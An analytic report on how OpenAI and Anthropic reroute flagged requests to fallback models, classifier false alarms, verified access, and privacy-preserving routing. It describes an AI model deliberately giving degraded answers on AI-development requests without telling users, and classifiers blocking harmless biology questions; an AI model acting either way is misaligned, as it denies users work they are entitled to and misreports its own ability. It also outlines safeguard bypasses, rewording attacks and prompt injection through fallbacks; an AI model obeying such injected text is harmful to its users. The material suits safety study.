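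In October, OpenAI changed the target. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), sensitive messages from users who had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model would now go to GPT-5 Instant, so that help arrived sooner. OpenAI said mental health experts had guided the updates. In September it had justified switching by the benefits of reasoning, and the new target gave up some of that reasoning for speed. Neither document compares the two models' answers, so outsiders can't tell from them whether GPT-5 Instant is as careful or whether OpenAI accepted somewhat worse answers to avoid a long wait.

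### Hacking requests in Codex

OpenAI began switching cybersecurity requests to another model when it released GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, Codex, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Vaughan's developer guide, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes three layers of protection. The model itself refuses plainly malicious requests, such as one to steal passwords. Automated monitors check the remaining traffic and send suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI reroutes all of its requests until the restriction lapses or the user resolves the flags through the company's verification programme. Codex displays a notice when it switches, and the response logs name the model that answered.

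Attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to fix the flaws or to exploit them. OpenAI warned that the monitors might affect legitimate developers during calibration. Vaughan collected complaints from developers working on login systems and network protocols or testing the security of their own software. In April, one developer reported being flagged during routine user interface work unrelated to security. OpenAI staff said the report would help them tune the classifier.

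These users did not always get the useful answer that switching is meant to provide. Vaughan notes that GPT-5.2 is stricter than the newer models about anything related to security, so an honest user could wait longer and still be refused. He advises developers to state a defensive purpose in their prompts and project files. If that works, it should also work for an attacker who types the same sentence.

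For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reversed the order by running a check before offering another model. When a request to one of the two stronger versions, Sol or Terra, looks risky, Codex pauses for a further automated check. If the answer passes, the same model continues. If not, the user sees a notice that OpenAI can't show the content. Codex may then offer a retry with Luna, a faster and less capable version that doesn't use this check. The user has to accept the switch, and OpenAI promises that this control won't change models silently. Giving users the choice is fairer to them, though less convenient. After many risky requests, the check may run on everything an account sends to Sol or Terra, including questions unrelated to security or biology, and OpenAI warns that reporting a mistake doesn't immediately end the extra checks.

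Companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) face a harsher rule. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if suspicious traffic exceeds certain thresholds, the customer gets an error and temporarily loses access to the model. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. If the customer doesn't attach a separate identifier to each of its users, the whole organisation may lose access. A company that puts all its staff and customers behind one router therefore needs to pass those identifiers on, or one person's requests could cut off everyone else.

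### How Claude Fable 5 falls back

Anthropic adopted switching on a larger scale when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fired, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

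Anthropic called switching models a "far better experience than an outright refusal". Switching also let the company release Fable 5 sooner. Anthropic knew its cautiously set classifiers would catch harmless requests, but considered this tolerable because those users would still get an answer from a strong model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

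Anthropic expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate could be much higher for some users. For example, if 4% of customers worked in biology and all their sessions triggered a fallback, while nobody else's did, the overall rate would be 4%, assuming every customer had the same number of sessions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity classifier. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second language model. The two results together determine whether to block the conversation. An independent router could not copy the first stage because it has access only to text. The classifiers were triggered on every one of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded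 that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging. It also reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could find the same vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's own account, then, the classifier interrupts programmers more often to stop Fable 5 from giving help that the fallback could also give.

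### What the user can control and what a block costs

A fallback in Claude lasts longer than one in ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, and that the original message may then trigger another fallback because it is still in the history. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a fallback.

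Users can turn off the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged". The classifiers still run, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request for Fable or manually send it to a weaker model. The setting addresses the complaint that a company shouldn't change models on a user's behalf, but not the complaint that the classifier was wrong.

On the API, by contrast, the customer has to opt in to fallbacks. Otherwise, a blocked request returns the status code for success, with a field that gives the reason for stopping. A router that checks only the status code would treat this as a normal reply, as it would the vLLM router's immediate refusals. Anthropic also offers an automatic mode that chooses the fallback by the category of the refusal, so the operator doesn't have to maintain a list of models.

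The charge for a blocked request depends on which classifier blocks it and when. If the block comes before any output, Anthropic charges for requests that trigger the biology, distillation or AI development classifiers, but not for those that trigger the cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that false alarms are rarest in the three categories it charges for. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the input and the text that had already appeared. Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer, at Opus rates, but gives a credit for having to process the conversation again. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a biologist who submitted 100,000 tokens of harmless lab notes could pay up to $1 for the blocked request alone.

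As Anthropic's models improve, more of them need a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the two newer Opus models, and together the company's help pages give these rules:

| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
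| Frontier AI development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model | Refusal | Refusal |

Anthropic routed biology requests from Fable to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August, so the help it considers safe to give a flagged user has increased as it has released newer models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same division, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, the public model, and access to Mythos by application.

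### The hidden limits on AI development work

Fable 5 originally had another restriction, which users could not see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described limits on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced ability. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the card, lists the methods as changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and a light form of retraining.

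Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

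Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, the company said, which let it launch quickly with very few false alarms.

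An attacker does learn from each visible fallback that the last wording failed, and can keep rewording until the notice stops appearing. But a hidden limit also deprives honest users of that information. If Fable gives an engineer poor advice about a training run, the engineer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or was limited, has no decision to appeal, and may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The doubt also extends well beyond 0.03% of traffic, since anyone working on AI might suspect a limit behind any weak answer.

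Flagged requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model, and API customers receive a reason. An Anthropic spokesperson warned that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers. The restriction remains, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic defended it by saying that its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems and that it doesn't want to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Neither reason addresses Howard's objection about who may use the model for frontier work. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

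### False alarms and the August retraining

Biology produced the clearest record of false alarms, because Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A small independent test in June measured the effect. seconds0, in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, with 15 from each of eight subjects:

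| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but if the true block rate for high-school biology had been 80%, the chance of all 15 being blocked would have been only about 3.5%. seconds0 ran the test through automated calls to Anthropic's coding tool without an active fallback, so each blocked question returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. Such an error could stop a longer automated task.

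On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the rules for what it should catch, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They had also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom.

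An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from fewer false alarms, more missed threats, or both. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate with the announcement. In August, Anthropic gave 85% as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but in *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, it gave 85% as the reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if nearly all the original fallbacks came from such questions, or if fallbacks for other biology questions fell by about the same proportion.

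The September release also cut cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws still go to Opus. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5.1's classifiers fire more often than Opus 5's, because the company wants a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

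Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The interruptions may also have lowered Fable 5.1's benchmark score. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long technical tasks, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although none of the tasks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the classifiers. paddo considers the gap real because the standard error is about two points for each model. But if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so chance could explain much of the 5.1-point gap.

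The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them may soon be out of date. This makes any of these figures hard for outsiders to check.

### Verified access for professionals

Classifiers have to infer a user's purpose from the text, which often doesn't reveal it for dual-use work. Both companies therefore let some professionals verify their identity and use stronger models with fewer restrictions. Verification lowers the probability of harm in the earlier calculation. If a request to test an exploit has a 5% chance of being malicious when it comes from the public and 0.1% when it comes from a verified security team, the public should get the weaker model and the team the stronger one.

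OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April it gave vetted users access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. By late 2026 it had two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, each requiring separate approval. By then it also had a model, GPT-6 Cyber, that it rated "Critical", a step above "High".

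In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divided access into three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Individuals can apply only for Defense, so an independent bug hunter may be unable to get permissions that a company with the same skills could. Anthropic may also turn organisations away if it can't confirm their identity, if a government might compel them to share their access, or if their main business isn't defence. It is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For the highest tier, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

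Critics of unequal access can point out that these rules favour large, established and mostly American organisations. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it. Anthropic says it wants to give these capabilities to as many defenders as it responsibly can, and that it is working with the government to approve more organisations in the US and abroad. It also offers all its enterprise customers Claude Security, a scanner that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in their code. These customers see the model's findings but can't give it instructions, so they get some of the benefit without being able to use the model for attacks.

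Verification also makes approved accounts worth stealing. Anthropic has given members of the Defense tier until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. A company also can't freely share its permissions through a router. OpenAI limits managed workspaces to approved internal users, and Anthropic requires separate approval before a member uses its access to do work for customers, so a router that serves both staff and customers has to keep the two groups apart.

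### When the weaker model is also less careful

A less capable model is less able to supply dangerous information, but it may also refuse fewer requests. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that the Fable 5.1 service, including its fallbacks, did slightly worse on alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone, because a fallback model answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Switching models can therefore produce a harmful answer where the original model would have refused.

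The argument that an attacker could have asked the weaker model directly doesn't cover prompt injection. Suppose a user asks Fable to summarise a web page on which an attacker has hidden malicious instructions. The attacker can't choose which model reads the page, but text that triggers the classifier can move the task to Opus 4.8, which is easier to manipulate. In one of Anthropic's tests, according to paddo, every successful attack on the Fable 5.1 service came through a fallback model. The test didn't compare the models evenly, because the classifier had sent the most suspicious requests to the fallback. Still, an operator who worries about injection should choose a fallback that resists it well, or stop the task.

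### What the public figures measure

Anthropic has published more evidence about its switching than OpenAI has, and most of it concerns whether the classifiers trigger. At launch, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks when the classifiers blocked its answers, but the test didn't include attempts to evade them. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even those using 30 known jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour), but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. For Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity classifiers caught essentially every harmful request in Anthropic's own test.

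These results are good evidence that the safeguards withhold Fable's extra ability from most people who try to misuse it, but they don't show that misuse fell. Anthropic never offered Fable to the public without the classifiers, so there is no earlier period for comparison, and a blocked attacker may have gone to another company's model. The reductions of 85% and 60% measure how often users were switched to a fallback model, not the effects on anyone else.

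OpenAI's announcements and help pages on cybersecurity give no rate of false alarms or missed attacks. OpenAI says only that it expects the API checks to affect a small portion of traffic. ChatGPT answered messages from users in distress without special routing until September 2025, so OpenAI could compare how often conversations before and after the change ended with a user in danger or in touch with a crisis line. Its announcements of the routing include no such comparison.

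## The case for keeping private text away from remote models

When OpenAI or Anthropic switches a flagged request to another model, the company already has the text. Supporters of local processing argue that a router should decide what may leave the user's machine or organisation before it sends anything. An operator can correct a bad answer but can't recall a medical record from another company's server. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) warn in *PAPILLON* that the provider may train later models on the text and that somebody may break into its servers.

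Langiu (2026), in *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling*, takes the strictest position, counting any secret in the outgoing text as a breach even if the provider deletes it immediately. Langiu also criticises cost routers such as FrugalGPT and RouteLLM for treating every request as equally confidential.

But the models an organisation can run itself are usually weaker than the remote ones. A router can redact the private parts of a request, keep the whole request on local models, have a local model rewrite it, or choose a route based on how sensitive it is. Every approach except rewriting depends on a detector that finds personal data.

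### Finding personal data token by token

A detector has to locate personal data in the text as well as determine whether any is present. The usual method, which the vLLM router's detector uses, gives every token a tag: B for the first token of an item, I for a later token in the same item, and O for everything else. In "Email Maria Lopez about Friday", the tags are O, B-PERSON, I-PERSON, O and O. The software then joins the B and I tokens into spans, each with a type and a confidence score.

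Many systems use more than one method to find personal data. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes production systems that combine fixed patterns for emails and card numbers with models that recognise names and places. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding and masking personal data, also combines the two. Patterns work well for items with a fixed format. In tests of *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a family of encoders for both safety and privacy checks, rules for email addresses had an F1 of 100% and rules for bank cards 95.5%. Recognising names depends more on context. On a legal and medical benchmark, a model trained specifically for that task recognised names better than GLiNER Guard did.

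OpenAI also publishes a privacy filter that tags eight types of data. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured its recall at 62.7% on 100 synthetic examples. Addresses outside the English-speaking world caused the most misses, and dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms. The examples came from only seven templates, so the recall figure is rough.

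According to Liu and colleagues, the vLLM router's own detector was trained on text that Presidio had annotated. If Presidio systematically misses some kind of name, the training data label those names as ordinary words, and the new detector may learn to miss them too.

### Rules with a list of permitted types

A clinic's booking assistant needs patients' email addresses but not their social security numbers. In the vLLM router, the clinic can write a rule that fires when the detector finds an item whose type is not on a permitted list and whose confidence reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the list contains only email addresses and phone numbers, an email address detected at 0.98 does not trigger the rule. A social security number detected at 0.90 triggers it, but one detected at 0.60 does not. The rule engine can combine this condition with the subject of the request,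 so a public chatbot on the same router can have a shorter list.

An earlier version, as Red Hat describes it, attaches the list to each model rather than to each rule, which makes it easy to see what each one may receive. With lists attached to rules, an operator who adds a remote model has to check every rule that can send requests to it.

A permitted list can block an omitted type of data only if the detector recognizes that type. Red Hat's types include names, ages, card numbers, addresses and company names, but not diagnoses, so a patient who writes that she has just tested positive for HIV, without giving her name, would not trigger the clinic's rule.

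### How small miss rates add up

Suppose a detector finds each personal item with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It would find all five items in a five-item request about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The other 23% of requests would leave the organisation still containing at least one personal item. The detector would have to find each item about 99% of the time to fully clean 95% of five-item requests. At the 62.7% recall measured for OpenAI's filter, it would fully clean only about 10% of them.

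In practice, misses tend to cluster. A detector that recognizes foreign addresses poorly may miss three in one message and none in the next ten. For the same average recall, clustering means that fewer requests leak private text, but each leak exposes more of it.

Missed items matter much less if the router keeps the whole request local as soon as it detects one private item. A request with five such items then goes to the remote model only if the detector misses all five. At 95% recall, the probability of that is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. Even at 62.7% recall, it is only about 0.7%. A detector can therefore be far too weak for redaction and still be adequate for choosing where to process a request. This advantage disappears when a request contains only one private item.

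### Redacting the text and restoring it afterwards

To redact a request, the router replaces each private item with a placeholder such as PERSON_1 and keeps a private table that links placeholders to originals. The remote model answers the redacted text, and the router puts the originals back into the answer. Numbered placeholders let the model tell two people apart. Some systems insert realistic fakes instead so that the text reads naturally, but they must use the same fake name for a person throughout, or the router can't reverse the substitution.

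Redaction can make the answer worse. Li and colleagues tested it on 237 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model judged whether each new answer was at least as good as ChatGPT's original. GPT-4o-mini met that standard for 88.2% of the original requests and 77.2% of the redacted ones. The test scored the answers without restoring the redacted items, and restoring them might have recovered part of the loss. Restoring them can't help when the model needed an item to write the answer, for example to tailor a job application to a particular company.

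The same test lists no leakage for redaction because of how it was designed. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini redact each request and then counted only what it had removed as private.

The type of a private detail doesn't determine whether the model needs it. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a peanut allergy, which matters if the user wants ideas for hiking snacks but not if the user wants a Python script that renames files. A redactor that works by type has to remove the allergy from both requests or from neither.

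Langiu tried using a general language model as the redactor. In a test with 1,000 synthetic prompts, a 7-billion-parameter model missed 420 of 3,250 secrets, or 12.9%. All the misses were in long documents that contained an organisation's secrets, such as keys buried in server logs, where the model missed 33.6%. If misses were independent, a model with that miss rate would remove every secret from a log containing five only about 13% of the time. A 30-billion-parameter model did worse on the hardest logs, missing 54.4%, while one with 70 billion parameters missed 3 of 250 secrets.

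These rates also depend heavily on the set-up. In an earlier run with 40 prompts, a model of the same family and size leaked at least one secret from every prompt, even though it cut the text by nearly half. This result weakens the paper's claim that shortening a prompt and protecting it are the same operation. Langiu concludes that fixed pattern rules should remove keys and similar items before a language model processes the text.

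### Keeping the request on local models

The simplest alternative is to let the router choose only among models on the organisation's own machines. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run locally, matched the original answers on 81.5% of the unredacted requests. That was a higher rate than the remote model achieved with redacted text, and it required sending no text off the machine.

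The gap is wider on harder questions. Huang and colleagues added irrelevant personal details to medical exam questions. GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 60.7% and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 47.3%. All these local models date from 2024, and an organisation that can run a larger, newer one should lose less accuracy.

An operator also has to check that a "local" pool is local. In the vLLM router, a rule selects models by name, and a separate step then chooses which provider's server runs the selected model, partly by price. If an outside company hosts the same open model, a rule that names only the model doesn't guarantee where the text goes, so the operator has to restrict the servers as well.

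Liu and colleagues' sample policy for a healthcare provider sends sensitive questions only to on-premise models, and it uses the subject of the request as one of its signals. A question about HIV would therefore stay on-premise even if the detector for personal data found nothing. The drawback is that harmless medical questions also stay on the weaker model. Langiu proposes finer gradations, sending fully cleaned text to free public services, low-risk text to ordinary commercial services, more sensitive text to providers in an approved jurisdiction, and the rest to the organisation's own hardware.

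### PAPILLON and rewriting by a local model

PAPILLON, the system that Li and colleagues built, tries to get the remote model's help without showing it the private details. It works in three steps:

1. A local model reads the request and writes a new prompt without the personal data.
2. The remote model answers the new prompt.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request to write the final reply.

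One user asked for a paraphrase of a text message about a named customer, whose clothes were ready for delivery and who had a suit to sell. PAPILLON sent the remote model only a request to paraphrase a message about a customer's attire and a suit for sale. The local model still had the original message, so it could put the name back.

Li and colleagues tuned the instructions for both local steps on 300 other requests, rewarding good answers and penalising leaked items. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, 85.5% of the final answers were at least as good as the originals, and on average 7.5% of the private items in a request reached the remote model. Before tuning, the figures were 71.8% and 17.4%. A one-billion-parameter local model leaked 39.3% of the items even after tuning. Requests here typically contained three private items. If leaks were independent,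 a 7.5% rate would mean that about one in five such requests still exposed at least one.

The gain over purely local processing is only four percentage points, which is nine or ten of the 237 requests. The judge is also imperfect, since people agreed with it on only about two-thirds of the 50 pairs of answers they checked. Much of the quality seems to come from the local model. When Li and colleagues replaced the remote model with GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored only 64.3% by itself, PAPILLON still reached 83.8%.

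PAPILLON raised the total bill for the remote model from 6.3 to 7.6 cents because the answers got longer. Li and colleagues give no figures for delay, but the local model has to write twice for each request, once before the remote call and once after it.

Huang and colleagues later compared PAPILLON with several alternatives, including a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained to rewrite requests. During training, a rewrite got the worst possible score if it contained any sensitive detail the task didn't need, and otherwise scored higher the more of the necessary details it kept. These are the results with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the local side:

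| Method | Everyday requests that leaked | Everyday answers as good as unprotected GPT-4o's | Medical questions that leaked | Medical answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio redaction | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| Local model only | None | 89.9% | None | 47.3% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

On everyday requests, redaction did no better than the local model and exposed unnecessary private details in nine out of ten cases. On the medical questions, the remote model's knowledge helped more, and every method that used it beat the local Qwen model. But this depends on the local model. With Llama 3.1 8B, PAPILLON answered 49.2% of the medical questions correctly, fewer than Llama did without remote help.

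The trained rewriter's low leak rates call for some caution because the test detects leaks the same way the training reward did. When Huang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o-mini to check for leaks, including details a reader could infer, they found at least one in 68.4% of the trained model's rewrites and 76.4% of PAPILLON's.

Rewriting also introduces errors that redaction can't. PAPILLON once turned a request to edit an email into a question about cheap transport. The trained rewriter added a pet Chihuahua to a question about a sick child, and about 7% of its rewrites contained a sensitive detail the user never mentioned.

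### When the context identifies the person

GPT-4o-mini flagged 50.8% of PAPILLON's rewrites as containing a combination of details that could identify someone. Most of the leaks it found were of this kind and involved no single identifying item.

A few details can identify someone without a name, number or address. Suppose that in a town of 50,000 adults, one in 100 is a nurse, one in 50 of the nurses is pregnant, and one in ten of the pregnant nurses works nights. Then 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1, so a message from a pregnant night nurse in that town identifies her. Privacy researchers call a text k-anonymous if at least k people fit its description.

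*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) added an estimate of k to PAPILLON. A language model lists the traits in a text and estimates what share of the population has each one, given the earlier traits. The system then multiplies the shares. The model makes these estimates from memory instead of real statistics. When it can't produce an estimate, the system may fall back on a population of 400 million, so a very rare trait with no known statistics could make a text look anonymous.

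The researchers then tuned PAPILLON for answer quality and a high k, but not for fewer leaked items. With Llama 3.1 8B, quality rose from 74.7% to 82.8%, leakage rose from 24.9% to 35.8%, and the anonymity score barely changed. Estimating k is therefore a useful extra check, but it doesn't replace counting leaked names and numbers.

### PRISM and routing by sensitivity

The systems described so far treat every private request the same way. PRISM (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses one of three routes for each request. Harmless requests go to the remote model, the most sensitive stay on a small local model, and the two models share the work on the requests in between.

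PRISM measures sensitivity by adding up weights for the names, places and similar items in a text, with a higher weight for a person's name than for a nationality. It also checks whether the text mentions a person or uses words such as "I". For example, "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" reveals more about the user than "Which country is Tokyo located in?" A small trained model converts these measurements into a probability for each route, and PRISM takes the most probable one.

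On the shared route, PRISM adds noise before any text leaves the machine. For each sensitive item, it first draws a type and then a value of that type. Each draw keeps the truth with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 alternatives at random. The number ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise, and with ε = 0 every option is equally likely. The main experiments used 0.3 for the type and 0.7 for the value. With five types and ten values, for instance, "Tokyo" would remain a place about 25% of the time, and a place would keep its true value about 18% of the time, so "Tokyo" would survive in about 5% of cases. The total budget of 1 guarantees that no output is more than e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely for one original item as for another.

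The remote model may therefore receive a request to plan a two-day trip to "Emma". It returns a sketch, an outline of at most 100 tokens, that might suggest exploring the city, visiting a museum or park, and eating somewhere casual. The small local model combines the sketch with the original request and has to supply the specific places in Tokyo itself.

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts, 40 each on travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The local models ran on a laptop graphics card, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10:

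| Method | Time per request | Energy used locally | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote model only | 5.1 s | 296 J | 8.14 |
| PRISM | 7.9 s | 687 J | 6.88 |
| Local model only | 17.8 s | 1,574 J | 5.09 |
| Noise on detected items only | 21.2 s | 1,771 J | 5.94 |
| Noise on all text | 20.6 s | 1,708 J | 5.72 |

PRISM was faster and scored higher on quality than every other method that offered some protection, but its averages include harmless prompts that it could send straight to the remote model. A router that randomly sent 78% of prompts to the remote model and the other 22% to the local one would have the same average time as PRISM and a quality score of about 7.5. PRISM presumably protects far more than such a router would, but the experiment didn't test whether private details could be recovered from what the remote model received, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

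The noise guarantee also covers only the items that the detector finds, and PRISM sends the rest of the text unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, PRISM replaces a patient's name with "IBM" but leaves her age, sex and symptoms in the text.

The formula that divides the privacy budget has a more basic error. Zhan and colleagues give a larger share to the type of a highly sensitive item, such as a name, and say this protects the type better. But a larger ε adds less noise, so the type is less protected. With five types, spending the whole budget of 1 on the type would preserve it about 40% of the time, compared with 20% if none were spent on it.

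*Privacy-R1* (2025) uses a trained policy to send each piece of a request to a local or remote model. The policy can send a sensitive piece to a remote model when keeping it local would make the answer worse, so the operator has to trust how the policy trades privacy against answer quality.

### Choosing a model without reading the request

All these methods let the router read everything. That is acceptable when the router runs on the user's own machine, but many routers belong to an outside company, which becomes another party that could lose or misuse the text. An employer's router raises a similar concern for staff, whose personal secrets Langiu would also protect from the employer's monitoring.

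Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The basic method is to split each number into random-looking shares. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 142 becomes 42. A user can then split 42 into 87 and 55, and 15 into 30 and 85. One computer adds 87 and 30 to get 17, and the other adds 55 and 85 to get 40. These results add up to 57, which is 42 + 15, yet neither computer has learned either of the user's numbers.

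The computers must exchange messages to multiply or compare numbers, but not to add them. A language model performs enormous numbers of multiplications, and some of its functions, such as exponentials, need many steps each. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that BERT can run more than 60 times slower this way.

PPRoute hides the request from routers that choose a model by comparing vectors. An encoder converts the request into a vector, and the router looks for the models whose vectors are closest to it, adjusting for price. PPRoute performs both steps on shares, so the router's owner never sees the request or its vector. To save time, it replaces the exponentials and other slow functions in the encoder with a simple one that turns negative numbers into zero, then retrains the encoder to imitate the original. To find the closest models, it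 compares every pair of scores at once and counts how many comparisons each model wins, which avoids the long series of messages that sorting would need.

A direct implementation took 183 to 199 seconds to route one request, while PPRoute took 8 to 10 seconds. Nearly all the saving came from the encoder, whose time fell from 189 to 7.4 seconds. Routing quality hardly changed. On the EmbedLLM dataset, one router's best accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.4%. A second router's fell from 56.2% to 56.0%, and it had to spend about 6% more to match the best single model. On the RouterBench dataset, best accuracy stayed at 79.4% for both routers.

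Eight seconds is still longer than the remote model in the PRISM test took to deliver a whole answer, and real networks could add more delay. The search for the closest models needs 52 rounds of messages, which took about 0.05 seconds in total on the fast link that Wu and colleagues assumed. If each round took 50 milliseconds, as it might over the internet, the search would spend 2.6 seconds on messages, and the encoder's messages would add to that.

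PPRoute protects the text only from the router. The chosen model still receives the request in readable form, and the choice of model can reveal something about the request. A user who wants to keep a diagnosis from every outside company also needs a local model or a rewrite of the request that removes it.

### Whether safety checks could run encrypted

The router's jailbreak and hazard detectors are also encoders, so in principle they could run on shares too. Liu and colleagues report that the router's trained detectors take 10 to 120 milliseconds. Sixty times that would be 0.6 to 7.2 seconds per check. The actual time would probably be longer, since PPRoute's encoder took 7.4 seconds even after its redesign, and it is much smaller than the vLLM router's encoders. PPRoute was also tested on at most 256 tokens of text, while an attack may appear deep in a long document.

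Encryption also slows the two-stage hazard classifier, which normally skips the second stage when the first detects no hazard. If the first result stays hidden, the computers have to run both stages every time. A guard model that writes its verdict token by token would be far slower still.

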